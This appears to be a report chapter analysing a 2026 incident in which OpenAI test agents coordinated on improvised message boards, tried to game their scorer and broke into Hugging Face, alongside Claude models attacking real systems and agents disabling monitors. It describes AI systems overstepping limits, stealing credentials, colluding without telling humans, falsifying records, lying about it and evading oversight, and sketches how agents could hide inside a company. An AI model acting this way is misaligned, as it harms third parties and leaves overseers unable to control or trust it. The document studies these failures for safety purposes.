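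On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how one agent decided its task was impossible and, late on 8 July, left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

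About 95 per cent of these agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, though with more safeguards. Most of the motive seems to have come from impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

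The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the findings about motives. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

### A mistake about the marking

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they could have submitted their answers and passed.

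They didn't, because some of them had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how an agent had got the flag as well as whether the flag was right. They thought it would detect their cheating from the record of their work and fail them. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned". But METR understands that OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents got the flag.

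The agents therefore spent days looking for a way to make cheating look legitimate. They turned to Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records there that would show how the scorer worked. METR's AI analysts sorted the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, and many agents had several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
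| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| To see what was there | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned them the work | 25 |
| To get the program they were attacking reset | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

METR had no time to check these labels closely. Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. OpenAI calls the effort a "failed metagame" because the agents broke into another company without improving their scores.

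The agents lacked what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people could pass on but haven't. Anyone who had set up the test at OpenAI could have supplied it in a sentence. The published paper misled the agents much as the circuit diagram misled the laser builders, because the people with the working version did something slightly different from what the document showed. Trial and error didn't help either, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, before it could learn its score. Some agents used their final submission to collect information about the scorer for other agents. The best result that METR traced was the first part of the command that started the scorer.

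This ignorance probably made the episode much larger. The agents had the correct flags by the morning of 9 July, two days before they broke into Hugging Face. If they had known how OpenAI marked the test, most would have had little reason to do anything but submit them. OpenAI would then have seen a model pass tasks that no model had passed before. A careful researcher might have been suspicious, but the result would have been easy to mistake for progress, unlike a break-in at another company.

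The false belief doesn't explain why the agents were willing to break rules. Agents in training had started leaving notes for one another in May, when one of them needed a missing file, and some had reached the internet without permission by the end of that month. The belief also wasn't unreasonable. If it had been true and the scorer had checked their methods, the agents would have had the same reason to attack.

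### Who noticed, and when

The agents' attack was very noisy. Fortune (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that they took about 17,600 actions, most of which "went nowhere". The agents still got in, since they could drop a failed approach and try another almost at once.

OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) together show how long it took people to understand what they were seeing:

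| Date | Who noticed | What they made of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | It saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | They traced an alert to agents taking the ExploitGym test, and advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 4–5 July | OpenAI's security responders | Heavy traffic from the agents had crashed an internal service; the responders found a break-in, repaired the service and let testing resume on 7 July |
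| 13 July | Hugging Face | It shut an intruder out of its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | It announced an attack by autonomous AI agents, without knowing whose they were |
| 17 July | OpenAI | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | They investigated a new alert on their own systems and saw no connection with Hugging Face |
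| 20 July | Both companies | They realised that they were investigating the same agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI | It told the public |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights how the two companies made the connection. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because its attacker had been using them.

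A failed attempt can only serve as a useful warning if people notice it and recognise it for what it is. OpenAI's staff noticed something three times before the break-in, and on 27 June they knew that the agents had improvised a message board. But the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board, and their team treated the problem as a flaw in a piece of software. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. This may be partly because staff were used to such incidents. An OpenAI employee told Booth (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026) that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

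The July outage is the best example of agents giving themselves away through clumsiness. They overloaded a service they depended on, so people investigated, and the responders' repairs wiped the messages the agents had written. But people drew a lesson about the software from the outage, and the agents had a new message board a day after testing resumed.

Hugging Face was better at noticing the attack. It was watching for intruders and used AI to pick out the important signals. It also recognised that AI agents were carrying out the attack. But it guessed that someone had either tricked a commercial model into helping or used a model without restrictions, and according to Booth it reported the attack to local police before it learned the source. For five days, the public evidence pointed to criminals using AI. People could learn that an AI company's agents had acted on their own only after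 the company traced the attack to itself and said so.

OpenAI already had a system that checks models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The agents' reasoning contained many remarks that would have given them away, so in this case detecting them only required a person or a program to read it.

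### What the agents taught one another

When OpenAI deleted the first set of messages, the agents lost very few of their skills. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents were leaving each other notes, and OpenAI found that the most serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common over one of the training runs that produced it. New agents therefore started with some of the habit in their weights and only had to find a new place to write.

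The agents could then hand work to one another. When the agent that had first asked for help was running low on computing budget, it passed its notes to a newly arrived agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that came directly or indirectly from this new agent.

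The agents also built simple institutions in a few days. One created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. Another had the same idea about five hours later, when the main board had become too crowded, and it caught on. Agents developed rules for claiming a task, asking others to hold off and vetoing a plan, but the rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name, and within about an hour agents were signing messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. METR found that at least one agent acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

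Technical discoveries spread fastest among the agents. On the morning of 11 July, about 20 per cent of the agents active on the board were taking part in the attack. After one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, participation rose to more than 90 per cent within hours. OpenAI says the agents then took less than 13 hours to go from controlling one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several.

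The agents spread their mistakes just as efficiently. New agents read on the board that the scorer was strict, and this belief set the direction of most of the later work. The 1,200 agents gave far fewer than 1,200 independent opinions, because nearly all of them ran on the same model and they were reading one another's messages. METR found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. Together they could do things that no single agent could, such as learn from an experiment that ended the experimenter's run. But in the week that METR studied, they never found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined.

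The agents were remarkably good at keeping their alliance together. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none of them tried. If each of 700 human plotters independently had a 1 per cent chance of informing on the rest, the chance that all of them stayed silent would be 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. A few agents refused to take part because they thought the attack was unethical, but they didn't tell a human either.

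This alliance was easy to hold together, though. Nearly all its members were copies of one model, they wanted the same thing, no rival was offering them anything better, and they had no human partners to keep happy. When one agent suggested emailing a real researcher to ask for access to some data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. So the episode shows AI agents pooling technical knowledge very quickly, but it gives little evidence of how they would manage people.

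### The internet that Claude took for a simulation

False beliefs also contributed to four break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models, though it is less clear that ignorance was to blame for these. In each case, Claude was doing a hacking exercise in which it had to find secret information on a fictional organisation's computer. According to the instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

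Anthropic reported three of these incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth from January, and examined the first three in detail:

- Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one, and went on to download user data and delete records.
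- An unreleased research model tested whether the internet it could reach was real, and decided that it was a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

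In July Anthropic attributed the attacks to something close to an operational failure, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. By September it no longer accepted those statements at face value. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence one piece at a time were much more likely to recognize that it came from real systems. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more readily that it might do real harm, but it behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

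Mythos 5 seems to have read the evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and found recklessness as well. If Mythos 5 had only lacked information, more information should have changed what it did. That was roughly what happened with Opus 4.7, which went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The OpenAI agents' error about the scorer looks more like ordinary ignorance, because it made their work harder. METR couldn't test this by telling the research model the truth, because OpenAI had locked the model away after the incident.

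Claude did not try to hide its actions in any of the four incidents, and no copy tried to coordinate with another. Yet the January incident went unreported until September. Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company found it in August only while collecting transcripts for METR to study.

A mistaken belief that a model professes can also make real harm look harmless. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, those that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had described its surroundings as simulated so often that the monitors treated the claim as true. In July, by contrast, ignorance had made the attack by OpenAI's agents more conspicuous than it needed to be.

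The Claude cases were otherwise much smaller than OpenAI's, and Anthropic says the models never pursued anything beyond the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, in which Mythos 5 misbehaved on the internet after the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it access.

### Whether cheating on a test is power-seeking

Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, thinks "rogue" is the wrong word for what OpenAI's agents did. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. On this view, the system cheated to complete its task.

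He is right that nothing published so far suggests a rebellion. The agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them. But he was speaking the day after OpenAI's announcement, before outsiders had seen the transcripts, which make it hard to say that the agents did what they were asked. Their instructions limited them to one flaw in one program. METR found that agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and it found no agent that decided the attack was allowed. One agent noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were already attacking, and concluded, "We should continue." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" is a fair word if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model had malicious goals of its own.

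Power-seeking, as this report defines it, doesn't require malice. The agents gained internet access, other people's passwords and control of computers at two companies, none of which OpenAI had intended. Some also took steps to keep their access. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample of 100 were interested in infrastructure or passwords in general, and some no longer considered whether their actions would help with their own task. The theory of power-seeking predicts this behavior for agents with almost any goal, even one as small as a test score.

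This power-seeking was still limited. The agents sought access because it might help with the test, and most stopped when their runs ended. Some that Hugging Face locked out waited in case the service came back. In Kokotajlo and Shah's terms, the July break-ins were a weak warning shot. They belong with the acts comparable to crimes in Shah's table, well short of a failed takeover attempt.

The agents' experiments on themselves also fit the earlier arithmetic about agents with little to lose. Some tests could easily end an agent's run, so organisers looked for volunteers that had nearly used up their computing budgets or were already "poisoned". One poisoned agent with plenty of budget left hesitated before agreeing. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," it reasoned. "Sacrifice rational." It was weighing a test score rather than its survival, so this is only a small-scale illustration.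 We can learn even less from the episode about whether an AI would wait, because a model that was biding its time would have done its hacking exercise and gone unnoticed.

### How clear the next warning might be

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, is much more alarmed than Woodward. She calls the July events a major warning shot and doubts that people will get another as clear before it is too late. Six months earlier, the typical case of cheating that companies had made public was a single agent editing the tests its code had to pass. She feels that the July events were more than half of the way from there to a full AI takeover.

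She expects the remaining steps to start inside an AI company rather than with armies or governments. Agents would first set up a hidden operation there, using the company's computers without permission. They would then weaken the systems meant to catch them and draw in newer models, while the company handed over more and more of its work. She thinks leading agents will probably be capable of the first step within about six months of the incident. METR's Frontier Risk Report had found that in February and March 2026 agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments, but could not make them robust.

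"More than half of the way" is an impression, and there is no scale to check it against. Cotra's doubt about future warnings has better support. The agents put a lot of effort into falsifying the record of their own actions, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained small, obvious tests that had worked. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and they reasoned only rarely and weakly about how to deceive people. Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden from human investigators if they had tried.

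That last step is where a knowledge gap would matter. To hide for months from the engineers who run a system, agents would have to know which alerts the engineers ignore, who reads the monthly computing bill, and what would make an engineer curious enough to open a log. Over several days, hundreds of agents working together failed to find out how their own test was marked, which suggests that they would have got some of these things wrong too. The evidence is thin, because agents that don't care whether people see them will look clumsy however skilled they are. The crash on 4 July shows that the agents attracted attention, but not whether they knew how to avoid it.

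A gap of this kind might also close sooner inside a company than outside it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained access to its internal messaging system, where staff write down much that never appears in published papers. The messages were of little use to these agents, which were looking for clues about a scorer, but agents that wanted to stay hidden could learn from them which alerts the staff had stopped reading.

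## Whether failures that are seen lead to lasting correction

OpenAI calls the July break-ins a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. The warning helps only if people fix what caused the break-ins before an AI tries something similar with more skill.

### Turning a forecast into evidence

For years, people worried about power-seeking AI had only arguments with which to persuade governments to act. This was hard because the rules would cost money immediately and the danger might never arrive. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that much stronger action may eventually be justified, depending on whether there is better evidence of imminent, concrete danger and whether we know enough about the danger to write rules for it. A visible failure provides some of that evidence and knowledge. It also lets politicians propose measures that their colleagues might have dismissed as science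 fiction a year earlier.

Engineers also learn from failures what to fix. American investigators examine every aeroplane crash in detail, and fatal accidents now happen less than once in 20 million flight hours. AI developers could learn the same way. Few safety teams would have thought to look for agents leaving one another messages in folder names, but OpenAI's team can now look for that.

### Recognising a problem and solving it

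The aviation figures come from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to the development of superhuman AI. They doubt that AI companies will learn like this, and explained why in August 2025 in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

They compare AI companies unfavourably with NASA. In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant pipe. They also worked out how the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. NASA later sent seven crews to land on the Moon, and six of them did.

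Nobody can take a model apart like that, because its behaviour comes from training, not design. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when a model misbehaves, its developers just retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare. They liken the developers to alchemists who saw their colleagues go mad but didn't know that mercury was the poison. Carlsmith also distinguishes recognising a problem from solving it, so he worries that punishing an AI for the lies people catch will teach it to tell lies they don't notice.

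OpenAI's response to the July incident looks partly like NASA's. The company could describe the break-ins flaw by flaw. It later reran the hacking test on models given the instructions and controls from the public version of ChatGPT, and found that their tendency to attack OpenAI's infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

It is harder to explain why models misbehave at all. In October OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened an internal system for detecting misbehaviour. One of them then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents were working on two coding tasks, and OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for what they did, the Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* (2026).

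One of OpenAI's remedies may also run into Carlsmith's problem. The company is making more use of graders that judge how a model did a task as well as whether it succeeded. The agents in July believed they had a grader like that, so they tried to make their cheating look legitimate. However, long training with such graders may affect a model very differently from a belief about one test. The new graders also reward a model for stopping when a task is impossible, which gives it an honest way to do well. That could make a big difference, since most of the trouble in July came from tasks no model had solved.

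### Alarms that become routine

Yudkowsky and Soares also worry about what they call the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. People get used to an alarm while AI systems are still too weak for it to matter. They then pay little attention as escape attempts gradually become more competent, and by the time one works, it is too late to respond.

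This could greatly reduce the value of repeated failures. Suppose the first visible failure has a 20 per cent chance of leading to lasting correction. If later failures have the same chance, the probability that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If the chance instead halves each time, the probability is

1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.05)…

which levels off at about 35 per cent, however many more failures there are.

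Staff inside OpenAI seem to have grown used to such incidents. Outside the company, the July break-ins made people more interested in lesser incidents. METR had already described 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions in May. After July, Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, asked OpenAI for a list of every escape. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and had told the public about 27 of those cases. A big enough shock can apparently make people take earlier warnings seriously, at least for a few months.

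### Blaming something else

An AI weak enough to fail visibly may also cause a disaster that people don't blame on AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon, AI companies would say the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer COVID as a precedent. Some experts had warned for years that a laboratory might leak a dangerous virus, and researchers still argue about whether COVID began that way. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that it did should have been enough for governments to ban the riskiest experiments. In August 2025 such experiments were still going on around the world with few restrictions.

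COVID may be an unusually hard case, because nobody could establish where the virus came from. OpenAI identified its own agents as the July attackers within about ten days of the break-in, but people still disagree about the cause. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). An OpenAI spokesman said the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the spokesman is right, improving security at OpenAI alone won't be enough, which is a good argument for rules that cover every major lab.

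Cotra thinks relying on better-secured test environments is a "losing battle". Sabin (2026) reports in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that Cotra expects agents with the same motives to search for holes much more skillfully in six months. Cotra wants developers to find out how to remove the motive to cheat, and she wants rules that apply to every company.

The July incident was also not very vivid. Agents accessed five of Hugging Face's customer datasets, and nobody was hurt. A 2021 criminal attack on the billing systems of an American fuel pipeline made a far bigger impression because drivers couldn't buy petrol. Cyberattacks also tend to increase demand for AI, since defenders want tools as fast as the attackers'.

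### What companies and governments did

Besides locking away the research model, OpenAI quickly delayed its most advanced training runs and moved staff to security and alignment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI now requires that the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored in all training and tests that involve tools. It says some of its new safeguards are a response to both the incident and the abilities of its next model, Astra.

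These changes had not made the monitoring secure three months after the break-ins. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. It is much better for hired testers to find these than for agents to, and this is roughly how aviation became safe.

The OECD's automatically written summary *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) says that in August OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for monitoring catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups. The work may well continue, but some of the team's tacit knowledge about responding to warnings may have been lost.

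Most of the official responses were requests for information. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Representative Casar told the company that its reply to an earlier letter was "insufficient" and that it had failed to release the logs he requested.

Some House members wanted new laws. A news report published by Rep. Lieu's office describes a Kill Switch Act that would let federal authorities halt AI models. Days after OpenAI's announcement, six members from both parties also proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. If Congress passed them, both measures would give outsiders more power than they had in July.

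California's lawsuit of 16 November could force OpenAI to change. It asks a court to stop practices that the state considers unlawful and to make the company give up any profits from them. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count them differently, but its orders would probably matter much more to a company of OpenAI's size.

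### What outside investigators could see

On 28 July METR proposed that independent researchers lead investigations of serious AI incidents or review them in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This is similar to air crash investigation, where investigators don't need the airline's permission. The researchers would establish what the agents did and what else they might have been willing to do, then look for the cause in the models' training. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally they could also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour went away. The investigation could take weeks or months.

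OpenAI set the terms of the six-day investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Fortune (2026) reports that the investigation covered roughly the week of the breach and excluded a separate break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The root causes were also out of scope, and the investigators couldn't run the research model. METR says OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. So OpenAI's limits on what the investigators could study were a bigger problem than its redactions.

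OpenAI's agents had also been using a German wiki as a message board. The site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent posted a workaround for the others. Researchers told Fortune that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests that employees had found out and shut the agents down. But OpenAI apparently chose not to disclose the episode. A company may solve its own problem by quietly stopping its agents, but this doesn't help other companies avoid the same failure.

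### Who learns more from a failure

People are better placed than AI systems to learn from a failed attempt because they can read private logs, rerun the model from any point and change the systems it attacked. OpenAI used its records of the incident to make its monitors better at recognising that kind of behaviour, while the research model is now locked away and cannot learn anything more.

Later models can still learn from its mistakes, because developers train them on text from the internet, which now includes detailed accounts of the incident, the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and the signs its staff missed. The agents lacked this sort of relational knowledge in July, but OpenAI has since published it.

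One model can also learn from what another leaves behind, without anyone publishing it. Axios reports that a different OpenAI model, from the same family as Astra, found material for a signing key left over from earlier agents' activity and used it to create a new administrator credential for itself.

Most technical details in an incident report soon stop being useful to an AI because the company repairs the flaws, but general lessons last longer. For example, a model might learn from the July reports that people read its reasoning, and stop writing its plans there. That would be a serious loss, since the agents' written reasoning contained the clearest evidence against them.

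Developers could leave incident reports out of the training data. Researchers sometimes put a marker in a document to make it easier to filter out, but nobody enforces the filtering. An agent with internet access could still look the reports up, as the July agents did with the paper about their own test. Keeping the reports secret would be worse, because other companies are running similar agents and need to know what to look for. It might make sense to publish what happened and why, and to tell only other developers and auditors exactly what the monitors still miss.

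People probably learn more than AI systems do from a failure that they notice and investigate properly. That advantage depends on an accurate record. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as other critical security systems, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence. The advantage also depends on someone examining the record, which Tokyo's officials didn't do for years after Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax attack.

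### The time available

Let T be the time between the first visible failure and the first attempt skilled enough to succeed. People correct the problem in time only if

D_notice + D_understand + D_agree + D_fix < T,

where the terms on the left are the delays before people notice the failure, understand it, agree on a response and put it into effect. An excellent remedy that takes three years is useless if T is two, while a mediocre one that takes a month might be enough.

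The July incident gives some idea of the delays. An agent left the first note for others on 12 May, and OpenAI understood what its agents had done on 20 July, ten weeks later. It announced its main changes five weeks after that. California sued nearly three months after the announcement, and a judgment could take years. The slower measures often last longer, since a company can abandon its own rules whenever they become inconvenient.

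NASA flew no astronauts for more than 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire. It could wait that long because the Moon was no harder to reach afterward. If Cotra is right about how much agents will improve in six months, an AI company that took 20 months to find a solution while continuing to train new models would be solving an out-of-date version of the problem.

T depends heavily on what the AI still has to learn. If it needs years of practice to keep a coalition of human allies together, even legislatures may have time to act. If it only needs to learn how to hide inside one company, T might be a few months. Pausing training can increase T before anyone knows how to fix the problem, as long as existing models don't keep learning in other ways. Researchers can also increase T by provoking failures in the laboratory, so that people see the first one earlier.

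Better communication might be the easiest way to gain time. If the team that noticed the message board in late May had told the people who could stop the tests, and those people had understood what it meant, OpenAI could have started fixing the problem before the break-in.

### Deciding in advance

People can agree on a response faster if they have already decided what they will do, and the response may also be more sensible. A shock gives an opportunity to whoever has a plan ready, whether or not the plan fits. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States answered the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do.

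The Institute for Security and Technology has adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It lists seven signs that people may be losing control of an AI system, including deception, resistance to shutdown and obtaining resources without permission. It then sets out a scale of severity:

| Level | What people have observed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No signs of loss of control |
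| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more signs in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have broken down, corrections don't work, and there is large-scale harm |

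The July incident would be hard to place on this scale. The agents were taking a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But they also took resources without permission, coordinated to get around human control, falsified records and harmed another company, which suggests level 4. A company rating its own incidents would have an obvious reason to choose the lower level, so someone else should probably decide.

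A scale also needs an action for each level, but the institute left specific measures to later publications. Three state legislators who cited the incident want AI companies to agree on a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Such a pact could, for example, require every member company to stop similar tests after a level 4 incident until outside investigators have reported.

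OpenAI has adopted a narrower rule of this kind. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under this rule, the on-call staff who let the hacking test continue on 27 June would have had to pause it if the system had classed the alert as one of the most severe.
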